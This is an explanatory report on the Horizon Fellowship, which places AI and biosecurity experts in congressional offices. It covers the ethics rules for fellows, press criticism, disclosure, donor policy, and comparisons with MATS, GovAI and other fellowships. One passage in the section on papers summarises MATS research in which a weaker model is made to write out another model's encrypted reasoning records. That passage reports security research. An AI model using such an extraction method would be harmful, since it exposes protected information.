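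That condition is awkward for a programme like Horizon's. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon exists to help fill talent needs, and offices want fellows largely because they need the help. Under the Senate guidance, a fellowship should not be a way of performing the core functions of Senate employees, yet fellows draft bills and brief members, as legislative staff do. Fellows also learn a great deal, so a senator can honestly decide that the condition is met, but the senator has an interest in deciding so because the office gets the fellow's help for free.

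The House manual says offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one example, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee can accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

The Senate guidance states its rule in two ways. The main text bars fellows funded primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. The answers to common questions apply the ban to any programme with an outside funder. Neither version defines "interest." If the word means only financial interest, a foundation that wants stricter AI laws but would earn nothing from them has no interest in an AI bill. If it also covers policy aims, the AI work of the two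 fellows whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed in the Senate in 2022 would be hard to justify.

Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* also requires anyone who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. Highly paid fellows must also file a personal financial disclosure. The threshold was $150,160 in 2025, which falls between the $130,000 Horizon offers fellows for 2027 and the $190,000 it offers senior fellows.

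The House has less control over fellows. According to its manual, the House expects paid fellows to follow the same rules as staff but technically cannot enforce them against people it does not employ. It advises offices to have fellows agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. Fellows also can't have House business cards.

None of these congressional rules applies to think tanks, where ten of the first 15 fellows worked.

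### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It covered current and former Horizon fellows who worked for four senators, two congressional committees and three federal departments, including the two photographed at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives. Politico also cited a web page where Open Philanthropy told applicants they would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress about technology.

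Politico had good evidence that fellows were close to the people writing AI policy, but it did not report what any fellow had advised or identify a provision that one had written. Fortune (2023) went further in its summary, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington." "Covertly" is too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first fellows, and Politico learned from Horizon's own website that Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI.

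Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and that they should not draft laws or educate members of Congress on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board.

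Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals," that its fellows disagreed about AI's existential dangers, and that Horizon did not direct them to particular congressional offices. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called it "misguided" to think money motivated the funders. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy.

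These are decent answers to a charge of greed, but Stretton's objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if the judge plans to give the profits away. And if Anthropic prospered, Moskovitz would have more to give to causes such as Horizon. But Stretton overstated his case when he said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. A philanthropy paid them. Its main donor had a stake in the industry, and its declared aim was to make AI safer.

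Former congressman David Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, using a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, and he and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also fund fellows.

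The comparison with other programmes shows that outside funding is normal in Congress, but Skaggs was asking whether offices and the public knew who provided the money. None of the host offices' statements quoted by Politico mentions Open Philanthropy, so we can't tell how much the offices knew.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. A spokesman for RAND, which employed Horizon fellows and had received Open Philanthropy grants, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can do both, but congressional committees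 have limited time for hearings.

Raji also objected to licensing. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, and she expected that only a few large companies could comply. Levine argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies but not smaller developers. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers before industry. The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff on the committee's own priorities, which included fairness and transparency as well as innovation.

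People in this network disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners." The network also had less influence over Congress than its critics feared. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 *Politico* article, reported that a campaign led by IBM and Meta was winning lawmakers over. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what the threat was before legislating. Fellows may still have shaped smaller decisions that no newspaper reported.

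### Export controls and Senator Banks

Two years later, the Washington Examiner made a more specific case about chips, pointing to the Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security, and to the fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office. While that fellow was there, Banks's office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote letters together raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's GAIN AI Act, an August 2025 bill favouring American chip buyers, later became part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

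The article shows that fellows worked on a subject many effective altruists have strong views about. This is hardly surprising for the first two, because export controls are part of their hosts' job.

The evidence about Banks is weaker. The *Examiner* shows that he had a fellow when his office wrote the letters, but not that the fellow worked on them or was still there when the office drafted the bill. His office did not answer the paper's question about the fellow's role. Even if the fellow drafted the bill, Banks may have asked for it because he was already worried about China. Warren's office shared the concern about Nvidia, and the *Examiner* does not report that she had a Horizon fellow.

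The article also does not report that a donor asked for the bill or discussed it with the fellow. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that hosts entirely determine fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. A reporter would need evidence such as drafts, emails or an account from someone in the office to show that a fellow or a donor decided the policy.

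The article gives better evidence of influence by RAND, a think tank, than by Horizon's fellows. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former member of Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls." No fellow is on record making a similar claim.

### AAAS fellows and AI companies

The much older AAAS fellowship programme has also received technology money. In December 2023, Bordelon, who had written Politico's investigation of Horizon, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35 percent of the money for a new group of AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon that Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds."

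The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023 and then asked friends at the companies for money. By October, AAAS had placed six fellows, one each with the Senate Banking Committee and five senators. Two of those senators, Heinrich and Rounds, already had Horizon fellows.

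AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Stretton was unconvinced and said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

His comparison fits the AAAS group better than it fits Horizon. The five companies would have to obey any AI laws the Senate passed, so their financial interest was more direct than Open Philanthropy's. But the main version of the Senate rule might apply more readily to Horizon, because it covers fellows whose funding comes "primarily" from one company, individual or industry. The companies paid only about a third of the cost of the AAAS group, while Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation paid for the whole first class of the Technology Policy Fellowship. The version that covers any outside funder would probably apply to both.

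TechCongress has tried to avoid the problem. It started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he considers it a "red flag" when applicants want to work only on AI. A generalist is less likely to have an agenda for one industry, but an office that needs someone who understands biological weapons or AI chips may prefer the specialists Horizon recruits.

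An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who hosted one of the AAAS fellows, told Bordelon that more money for expert staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that if Congress won't pay for expertise, "you're left taking what people are willing to give you."

### The campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, has accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has called its ideology "dangerous." In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) links the attacks to the administration's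 wish to prevent AI regulation, which it fears would help China and hurt the stock market.

Some of President Trump's allies are also suspicious of groups with similar origins. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI rules. The campaign grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, and critics suspected that wealthy donors were secretly backing it. Its leader, Amy Kremer, replied that the campaign had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the center for several years.

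Horizon is open to the same suspicion because of its origins in Open Philanthropy, and placing fellows with Republicans may not do much to reduce it. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, argues that the effective altruism movement hires Republican lobbyists as cover. Someone who believes that could see Horizon's fellows in Republican offices the same way.

The danger is greatest in the executive branch, where political appointees can decide whom an agency accepts. The Department of Defense has hosted Horizon fellows since the first class. If a fellow is there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the department can end the assignment at any time and refuse to certify the nonprofit for new ones.

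No public evidence shows that any agency has done this to Horizon, or that a host has turned down a fellow because of the attacks. Neither article mentions Horizon. Horizon was still advertising executive branch placements for 2027, but applications closed on August 30, before the Department of War's post. The next test will come in April 2027, when that class starts looking for hosts.

### Refusing donors who want policy outcomes

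Horizon has a written fundraising policy, which Zwetsloot described to the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023. It says that Horizon works independently of its donors and will not take money from prospective donors who seem to want to use the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes."

A donor might want Congress to require licences for advanced AI and own part of a company that could easily get one. If the donor offered Horizon $1 million for fellows who would promote licensing, Horizon would have to refuse under the policy. The policy is useful against such an offer, and staff can cite it when a rich person makes an improper request.

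A more careful donor will say only that Congress needs more people who understand the dangers of AI. Horizon could accept a gift made for that reason without breaking its policy, because greater expertise is not a specific policy outcome. Open Philanthropy started the fellowship for a similar reason, and it could expect some fellows to agree with it without asking for any particular legislation.

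Horizon also enforces the policy itself. It has to judge what donors want, and it loses money whenever it rejects one. Its large reserves make refusal easier, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever turned a donor down.

### Host control of the work

Horizon mainly answers critics by saying that the host directs the fellow, and host offices such as Senator Heinrich's have said the same. In our example, Horizon cannot order a fellow to draft the licensing bill, and a fellow who drafts one unasked still needs the senator to introduce it.

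The strongest protection against direct orders from a donor is probably that senators have to answer to voters and their offices can remove a fellow who causes trouble.

Host control works less well against influence that comes through expertise. An office often takes a fellow because nobody else there understands the subject. If a senator asks for three ways to regulate advanced AI, the fellow chooses which three to describe and which experts to call. A supervisor may not notice that the memo leaves out a good alternative to licensing. The fellow may not notice either, if everyone they trained with thinks about the problem in the same way. Permanent staff and lobbyists can also slant advice this way, though a lobbyist's client is usually easier to identify.

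Host control can also conflict with the ethics rules, because a host who decides everything can assign the fellow to a bill in which the donor has an interest. In Congress, the rules limit the host's freedom to choose the fellow's work, although Zwetsloot and the host offices treat that freedom as a protection.

### Disclosure

Skaggs wanted disclosure, and the Senate already requires some. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared lists of former fellows with the two forms the Senate requires, an agreement to follow the code of conduct and a supervisor's report on pay.

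| Fellows | Senate placements | At least one form on file | Both forms on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42 percent | 30 percent |
| AAAS, 2017–18 only | 26 | not given | 50 percent |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37 percent | 26 percent |

About 14 percent of the 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's pay, though compliance may have improved since. The reports were available only on paper at a Senate office, which POGO later said had become even harder to visit during the pandemic.

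Even a correctly completed form would not reveal the donor in our example, because it would list only the fellow's salary and the organisation paying it, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. POGO found the same problem with a fellowship for Asian Pacific Americans, whose sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows' forms correctly named only the fellowship organisation. Horizon could list its large donors next to each fellow's name, but much of its money has come through donor-advised funds, and it may have promised some of those donors anonymity.

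The House requires no such report. Six groups, including POGO and the National Taxpayers Union, sent it a letter asking it to adopt the Senate's rule (POGO, *Congress*, 2016). POGO voluntarily publishes a similar report for each of its own fellows in Congress.

Corporate sponsors are sometimes more visible. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation described two of its technology fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, Horizon's partner in its AI policy workshops, told Bordelon that this was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. Visitors to the offices where the fellows worked could at least find out who was paying them. Disclosure does not by itself prevent sponsors from gaining influence, but it lets senators, reporters and rival lobbyists ask about that influence.

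### Varied donors

A nonprofit that depends on one donor has to worry about losing that donor, but one with 20 donors of similar size can ignore an improper request from any of them. In our example, if the donor who favours licensing threatened to leave, Horizon could let them go.

Horizon has moved in this direction since its first year, but its use of donor-advised funds makes it impossible to tell how many independent donors it now has.

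Having a variety of donors also helps less if they want the same thing. Five competing companies paid for part of the AAAS group, and all five could benefit from weaker AI rules. Twenty donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk would protect Horizon from the influence of any one of them, but its staff would still know what most of its supporters wanted. To reduce that shared influence, Horizon would need money from people who disagree about AI policy, including some who think the risks are exaggerated. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this.

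### Keeping fellows off subjects in which donors have an interest

Stretton's remedy goes furthest, and both chambers' rules already include a version of it. In our example, the senator would have to assign the licensing bill to someone other than the fellow. This would work whatever the donor intended, and even if the fellow didn't know who the donor was, as long as someone in the office did.

Congress has not enforced its rules reliably. POGO describes the case of Benjamin Reinke, a fellow on the Senate energy committee whom the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000. He wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on a large energy bill and some of its amendments. The society endorsed the bill after senators added nuclear provisions that matched several of its positions. POGO could not tell which sections Reinke had worked on, and the society said it kept an "arms-length relationship"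 with its fellows. The case was unusually easy to spot because Reinke had described his work in public.

A strict ban would badly damage Horizon. Its largest known donor cares about AI and biosecurity, and most of its fellows are experts in one of those fields. If policy aims count as an interest, an AI fellow in the Senate might have to spend the year on farm subsidies. The same reading would also cause problems for scientific societies that send chemists or geologists to Congress because they want better policy in those fields.

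A narrower ban would cover only financial interests. Horizon could ask its major donors about large holdings in AI and biotechnology companies, disclose them to the host, and ask it to keep fellows off bills that would especially benefit those companies. Our fellow could then not work on the licensing bill but could still work on pandemic preparedness. The ban would not cover donors who want a law for moral or political reasons, whom Horizon's critics have mostly worried about.

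POGO has two further rules for its own fellows that Horizon could copy more easily. It asks finalists about their other affiliations and requires some to sell assets or stay out of certain work, which would suit a fellow who arrives from OpenAI with shares in the company. While fellows are in Congress, POGO also talks to them only about employment matters such as pay and administration. That rule would be harder for Horizon to adopt because it offers fellows mentors and career advice during their placements, but it could keep the career advice and still forbid its staff to discuss pending bills with them.

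## How preparing policy staff differs from training technical researchers

A programme for technical researchers has little need for rules about discussing pending bills with its fellows. A donor who worries about AI can openly pay for research on the danger and can expect the researchers to share the worry. One large programme of this kind, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), pairs fellows with established researchers for 12 weeks of full-time work on making advanced AI safe, mostly in Berkeley, California, or London. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind the Horizon Fellowship.

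GovAI, a think tank, runs a fellowship in Washington that has features of both policy staff preparation and technical research training. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend three months researching an AI policy question of their choice under a supervisor.

| | Horizon Fellowship | MATS | GovAI in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 12 months, or 6 for junior fellows | 12 weeks | 3 months |
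| Extension | A second term | 6 to 12 months | None advertised |
| Recent class | 35 | About 120 | About 20 |
| Pay | $130,000 a year plus $17,000 for benefits | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals | $21,000 in total |
| US work rights needed | Yes | No | Yes |

The Horizon salary in the table is for the middle of three levels. Most MATS fellows stay longer than the table shows, because about three-quarters continue into the extension, according to MATS (2026). MATS also gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times their stipend. Policy fellows have no comparable expense.

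### What limits the number of places

MATS is short of mentors. For its summer 2026 class, 2,203 people applied and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or work test and ranked 189 as people they wanted to take. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list. It had about 100 mentors, so most could take only one fellow.

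In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described the same shortage of supervisors across the field. Many talented juniors want to enter, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little help, which makes it harder for juniors to become senior. MATS saves its mentors some time by employing research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help when a project stalls, but the mentor still has to judge whether the research question is good.

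A congressional office gives up less by taking a fellow than a research mentor does by taking a junior researcher. The fellow does work that an aide would otherwise do, and someone in the office already has the job of checking it. A junior researcher may take more of a mentor's time in the first months than they save. This helps explain why congressional offices have wanted more fellows than the programmes could send, and why Horizon named its own staff capacity, rather than a lack of hosts, as the main obstacle to growth.

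Willing hosts are probably scarcer in federal agencies, given the clearance delays and staff losses there. But Horizon can hire and train another programme manager within a year or so, while training a senior researcher takes much longer.

### Who directs the work

MATS fellows have considerable influence over their subject before they start, because they apply to particular mentors and the final matching uses both sides' rankings. After that, their freedom depends on the mentor. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a mentor working on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything useful and feasible. Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out before stating their preferences.

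A Horizon fellow chooses an office and then does what the office needs. If a senator has a hearing on Thursday, the fellow prepares for it, even if that means dropping a more interesting question about biosecurity. Someone who wants to follow one idea for six months will probably find this frustrating.

The two programmes also differ in how far an interested party may direct a fellow. Anthropic's employees can supervise research by people MATS pays, and readers of the paper can see who worked on it and judge it accordingly. But it would be a scandal if an Anthropic employee directed a Senate fellow's work on an AI bill.

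### Papers and memos

MATS fellows have produced more than 220 research papers since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In one from August 2026, Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues studied the encrypted records of a model's reasoning that AI companies send to users. They found that a weaker model from the same company could be made to write out the hidden text when given a record. Other researchers can try the same attack, and the companies can check whether their fixes stop it.

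A policy fellow's memo usually goes to a few people in one office, without the fellow's name on it. Mistakes may never be discovered, and good memos are just as hard for outsiders to see, so policy fellowships are harder to evaluate than research programmes.

Papers take longer to have an effect than memos, which can affect an amendment in the week a fellow writes them. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 12 of the 33 respondents from the two latest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 22 of the 30 from the two cohorts before. The survey was voluntary, so the true rates are probably lower.

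### Citizenship and residence

MATS accepts adults of any nationality, and about half its fellows are from outside the United States. It can provide J-1 exchange visitor visas to those who come to Berkeley. People who have trouble getting one may be able to work from London instead, though MATS does not help with British visas. Some mentors also take remote fellows.

Horizon fellows must live in the Washington area during their placement, and the notice for the 2027 fellowship also requires them to be able to start by August 2027. Horizon does not accept anyone who needs a visa. The main obstacle is probably that many government jobs require citizenship, rather than the visa paperwork, since the Horizon Institute for Public Service offered sponsorship to its own staff in January 2026.

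A policy fellowship is also hard to copy abroad. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it might support a similar one elsewhere, most likely in Britain. Such a programme would need new host organisations and a new course, because knowing how a Senate committee works is of little use in the British government. MATS, by contrast, can give much the same training in London as in Berkeley.

### Parties, elections and turnover

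MATS tells applicants that reducing the risks from powerful AI is one of the world's most urgent problems. If Horizon recruited the same way, it could lose host offices, because some would see the fellowship as a campaign for regulation. A policy fellow has to be acceptable to a supervisor who may doubt that the risks exist, and often to the other party's staff.

The people MATS interviewed considered this a separate skill from analysis. They said successful policy candidates could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. This finding is weaker than the one about mentors because MATS conducted fewer interviews about governance than about technical research. But it fits Open Philanthropy's decision to give temperament more weight than knowledge when it chose its first class.

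Elections can quickly undo a policy fellow's work. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. If the other party takes control of a committee, the fellow's supervisor may lose their job, and a fellow who has spent a year earning that supervisor's trust must start over with someone else. Lisa Einstein's AI team at CISA lost its planned recruits within weeks of a change of president.

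Either party can still use a technical paper after an election, but a finding about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next. Some teams at AI companies told MATS in 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. By contrast, a fellow who knows how a conference committee reconciles two versions of a bill will still be able to use that knowledge in 2030.

### Employers afterwards

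Former MATS fellows have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and to nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR. MATS reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work on AI safety or security and that 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Horizon's alumni have gone to agencies such as the State Department and the Department of War.

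In both fields, the best way to get hired is to have already worked with the employer or with someone the employer trusts. The MATS interviewees valued this more than credentials or even publications. MATS mentors often work at the organisations that are hiring, so the 12-week programme also serves as a long interview. The Senate Commerce Committee likewise hired its first Horizon fellow after seeing the fellow's work.

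Higher pay in industry is a bigger problem for Horizon than for MATS. An AI company can usually pay more than a congressional committee or a federal agency, and it may want to hire a former fellow because they understand Washington. MATS achieves its aim when one of its fellows takes a safety job at Anthropic, but when a Horizon fellow does the same, the government loses someone Horizon trained to work there.

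### A machine learning doctorate in 2027

Suppose an American citizen who finishes a doctorate in machine learning in December 2026 gets offers from both Horizon and MATS. She applied to Horizon by August 30 and to MATS by September 6. MATS sends its offers in early to mid-November, and Horizon plans to make most of its own by the end of that month, so she may have to answer MATS before she hears from Horizon.

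If she chooses MATS, she starts in Berkeley on January 19 and finishes on April 10. She receives about $19,200, plus housing, meals and travel. She writes a research plan midway and presents a poster at the end. She can also apply for an extension that starts about two weeks later and pays $7,680 a month, or $92,160 over a full year, though she may have to pay her own rent from it. MATS accepts roughly 80 percent of extension applicants.

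If she chooses Horizon, she starts training in January 2027, but her salary doesn't start until she begins work around July, so she needs another income until then. Her doctorate puts her at the "fellow" level even if she has never had a full-time job. Her salary and benefits allowance total $147,000 a year, about 60 percent more than the MATS extension pays. By the end of December, she would have received about $73,500 from Horizon, compared with about $82,000 from MATS if she went straight into the extension.

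After a year at MATS, in January 2028, she can show employers a poster, quite possibly a paper, and a reference from a mentor they may have heard of. People who don't know her can judge her by the paper. After a year in a Senate office, in July 2028, she can describe the bills and hearings she worked on, except for anything the office considers confidential. Her best evidence is what her supervisor will tell employers by phone. A second term would run through the November 2028 presidential election and the January 2029 change of administration, when many offices will be hiring and others will be closing.

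Going from research to policy is probably easier than the reverse. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, she could do MATS and a six-month extension, finish in October 2027, and start training in January 2028 for a placement that year, with a stronger claim to expertise. If she went to Washington first and applied to MATS in 2028, she would have spent at least a year away from experiments in a field whose tools change fast, and she would be competing with people who hadn't been away.

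She might manage both MATS and Horizon in 2027 if both programmes agreed. The dates allow it, because Horizon designs its training to fit around a job and its matching begins only days before MATS ends. She would be tired, working 40 hours a week for MATS and perhaps 7 to 10 more for Horizon. She would also have to interview with offices in the spring and give up the MATS extension.

A foreign student who needs a visa can choose only MATS. A student with a green card can also choose Horizon, but would probably end up at a think tank.

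### Programmes and people in between

The contrast is greatest for fellows in Congress and the agencies. Fellows at think tanks can publish under their own names and build a record that outsiders can check. A Horizon fellow at Carnegie may spend the working day more like a MATS governance fellow than like a Horizon fellow in the Senate.

MATS also trains people for policy. In summer 2026, 17 of the 445 applicants who chose its policy and strategy track got offers, as did 20 of the 373 who chose technical governance. Some people chose several tracks, so these numbers overlap. For 2027, MATS is looking for policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security and US-China relations. Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022 and 2023, later founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

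GovAI's fellowship is the closest to midway between preparing policy staff and training researchers. Its fellows need US work rights and live in Washington, as Horizon's do, and it stresses bipartisanship. But they choose their own topics and can finish with anything from a journal article to an opinion piece. GovAI publicises the projects afterwards, most recently in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The next summer fellowship runs from June 7 to August 27, 2027, and applications closed on November 22, according to GovAI. Congressional staff and think tank researchers may be able to do it part-time, so they can learn more about AI without leaving their jobs.

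A researcher spends three months at GovAI, compared with a year with Horizon, and leaves with something to publish but learns less about how an office works. The MATS interviewees considered placements in real policy processes far more valuable than isolated policy projects, because much of what a staffer knows is hard to learn from reading.

When Open Philanthropy announced its fellowship in 2021, it hoped to produce more "translators" between communities, such as research and policy or technical and non-technical people. It thought people could become good translators by changing employers and cultures every few years, and it encouraged applications even from those who were fairly sure they did not want to spend their whole career in government. It expected some fellows to go on to AI governance jobs at technology firms and to do those jobs better because of their policy experience.

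A policy staffer who has run safety tests can tell a committee when a bill requires a test nobody knows how to perform. If they return to a company, they can explain why the committee wanted the test. But staffers who leave government every few years do not give it the permanent expertise that Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy it needed. Moves between companies and Congress also attract suspicion, as Politico's coverage of Senator Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI showed.

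### Whether researchers neglect Washington

In the LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (November 2026) argued that AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area treat Washington as beyond their control. Their conversations about competition between AI companies tend to end with someone remarking that more regulation is needed, as if nobody present could affect its content. Yet Congress may pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session, and few voters or party leaders have fixed views on the details. Staffers sometimes write bills or amendments, and many want to know more about AI but are unsure whom to trust.

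The post's main example is a proposal for "independent verification organisations," evaluators that the government would license to check AI systems. People involved in drafting bills told ethanelasky about possible conditions. One would admit only for-profit companies. Another would exclude evaluators that took money from funders with ties to AI companies, which might cover anyone funded by Coefficient Giving because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. These conditions could shut out METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known testers of dangerous AI behaviour. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a MATS alumnus and says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme.

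The conversations were private, the event's rules prevent ethanelasky from naming the speakers, and no draft is public, so readers can't tell how serious the proposals are. Still, the example shows that a little-noticed clause could decide whose safety research counts in law, and that researchers can't always avoid politics by staying out of Washington. A Horizon fellow with technical training might spot the problem, but if the clause covered Coefficient Giving's grantees, the fellow's advice would raise the conflict of interest that Horizon's critics have complained about.

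Researchers can follow most of the post's advice without changing careers. It suggests that they read the bills, write a memo of up to three pages and talk to the AI staffer in their own representative's office, which takes several hours. It recommends the Horizon Fellowship to people who want to become staffers but can't get hired on their technical background alone. According to ethanelasky, staffers working on AI safety bills are especially keen to hear from current and former employees of AI companies, so a researcher may help them more by keeping a research job and visiting occasionally.

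The case for staying in research is strongest for people who could soon supervise others. If mentors are the bottleneck, then when a promising researcher leaves to work in the Senate, the field also loses the junior researchers they would have trained. Lawmakers need the research too, since a law that requires safety tests achieves little if the tests don't work.

The case for technical research is weaker for someone who would mainly run experiments on other people's ideas. Many organisations told MATS that they wanted such people in 2025 but expected AI to take over much of the work within two to five years. MATS also had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so someone a mentor had already ranked could probably take our doctoral graduate's place if she turned it down. Horizon would fill her place too, but perhaps with a lawyer or a biologist, and few congressional offices have anyone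 who has trained a machine learning model. She would probably be harder to replace in Washington, if she can tolerate a job with many meetings.

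## Measuring whether the fellowship works

Horizon's main published evidence is its retention rate, the share of former fellows who stay in policy or government work. The rate is high, though slightly lower than when the first classes finished.

| Date | Published by | Claim | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Founders Pledge | 100 percent stayed in policy and public service | Fellows who had finished, out of more than 50 placed |
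| 2025 | Horizon, notice for the 2026 class | More than 90 percent moved into full-time policy or government roles | "Dozens" of alumni |
| July 2026 | Horizon, notice for the 2027 class | Over 90 percent moved into full-time policy or government roles | Alumni, number not given |

Founders Pledge did not give the number of fellows who had finished. It was probably no more than about 40, because most of the 2024 class would still have been in their placements. The word "dozens" comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and does not appear in the later notice that Binghamton University posted. If Horizon had 60 alumni, "more than 90 percent" would mean at most five had left policy.

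Horizon also publishes larger totals that include its other programmes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service credited the fellowship with helping more than 100 experts fill policy roles by January 2026, a figure that probably includes the 35 people then in training. Adding the job moves it credits to its events, advising and headhunting could easily bring the total above 150, so Longterm Wiki's figure for fellows placed may cover all programmes. Retention can't be calculated from such a total, because most of the extra people were never fellows.

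"Policy and government" is also a broad category that includes think tanks, so a fellow who starts at Brookings and stays there counts as retained without ever working for the government. Horizon doesn't explain in its notices whether a policy job at an AI company counts. It also counts people who moved into a policy or government role after the fellowship, even if they have since left. Lisa Einstein would presumably count, although she left CISA in February 2025.

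### Comparing retention across fellowships

TechCongress's success rate depends heavily on which outcome is counted. In a recruitment notice, it reports that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. But its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) found that 35 of 130 fellows, or 27 percent, became full-time congressional staff.

According to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, about half of each AAAS fellowship class stay in policy, a quarter return to their previous field and a quarter try something new. Scientists with doctorates work in California's state government through a fellowship modelled on the AAAS one. Alberts and colleagues (2025), who helped create or run the California fellowship, report that 84 percent of its alumni work in policy-related careers.

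| Fellowship | Share who stay | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90 percent | A full-time policy or government role |
| California | 84 percent | A policy-related career, including 36 percent in state government |
| TechCongress | Over two-thirds | The public sector |
| TechCongress | 27 percent | A full-time job on congressional staff |
| AAAS | About half | "The policy arena" |

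Horizon's rate is the highest, but this doesn't mean its training is the best. AAAS accepts professors on sabbatical, who have jobs to return to. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*, which covers AAAS fellows at the US Agency for International Development from 2018 to 2022, describes the programme as "agnostic" about where alumni go. Horizon looks for people who want careers in policy, so it should expect more of them to stay.

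### What retention leaves out

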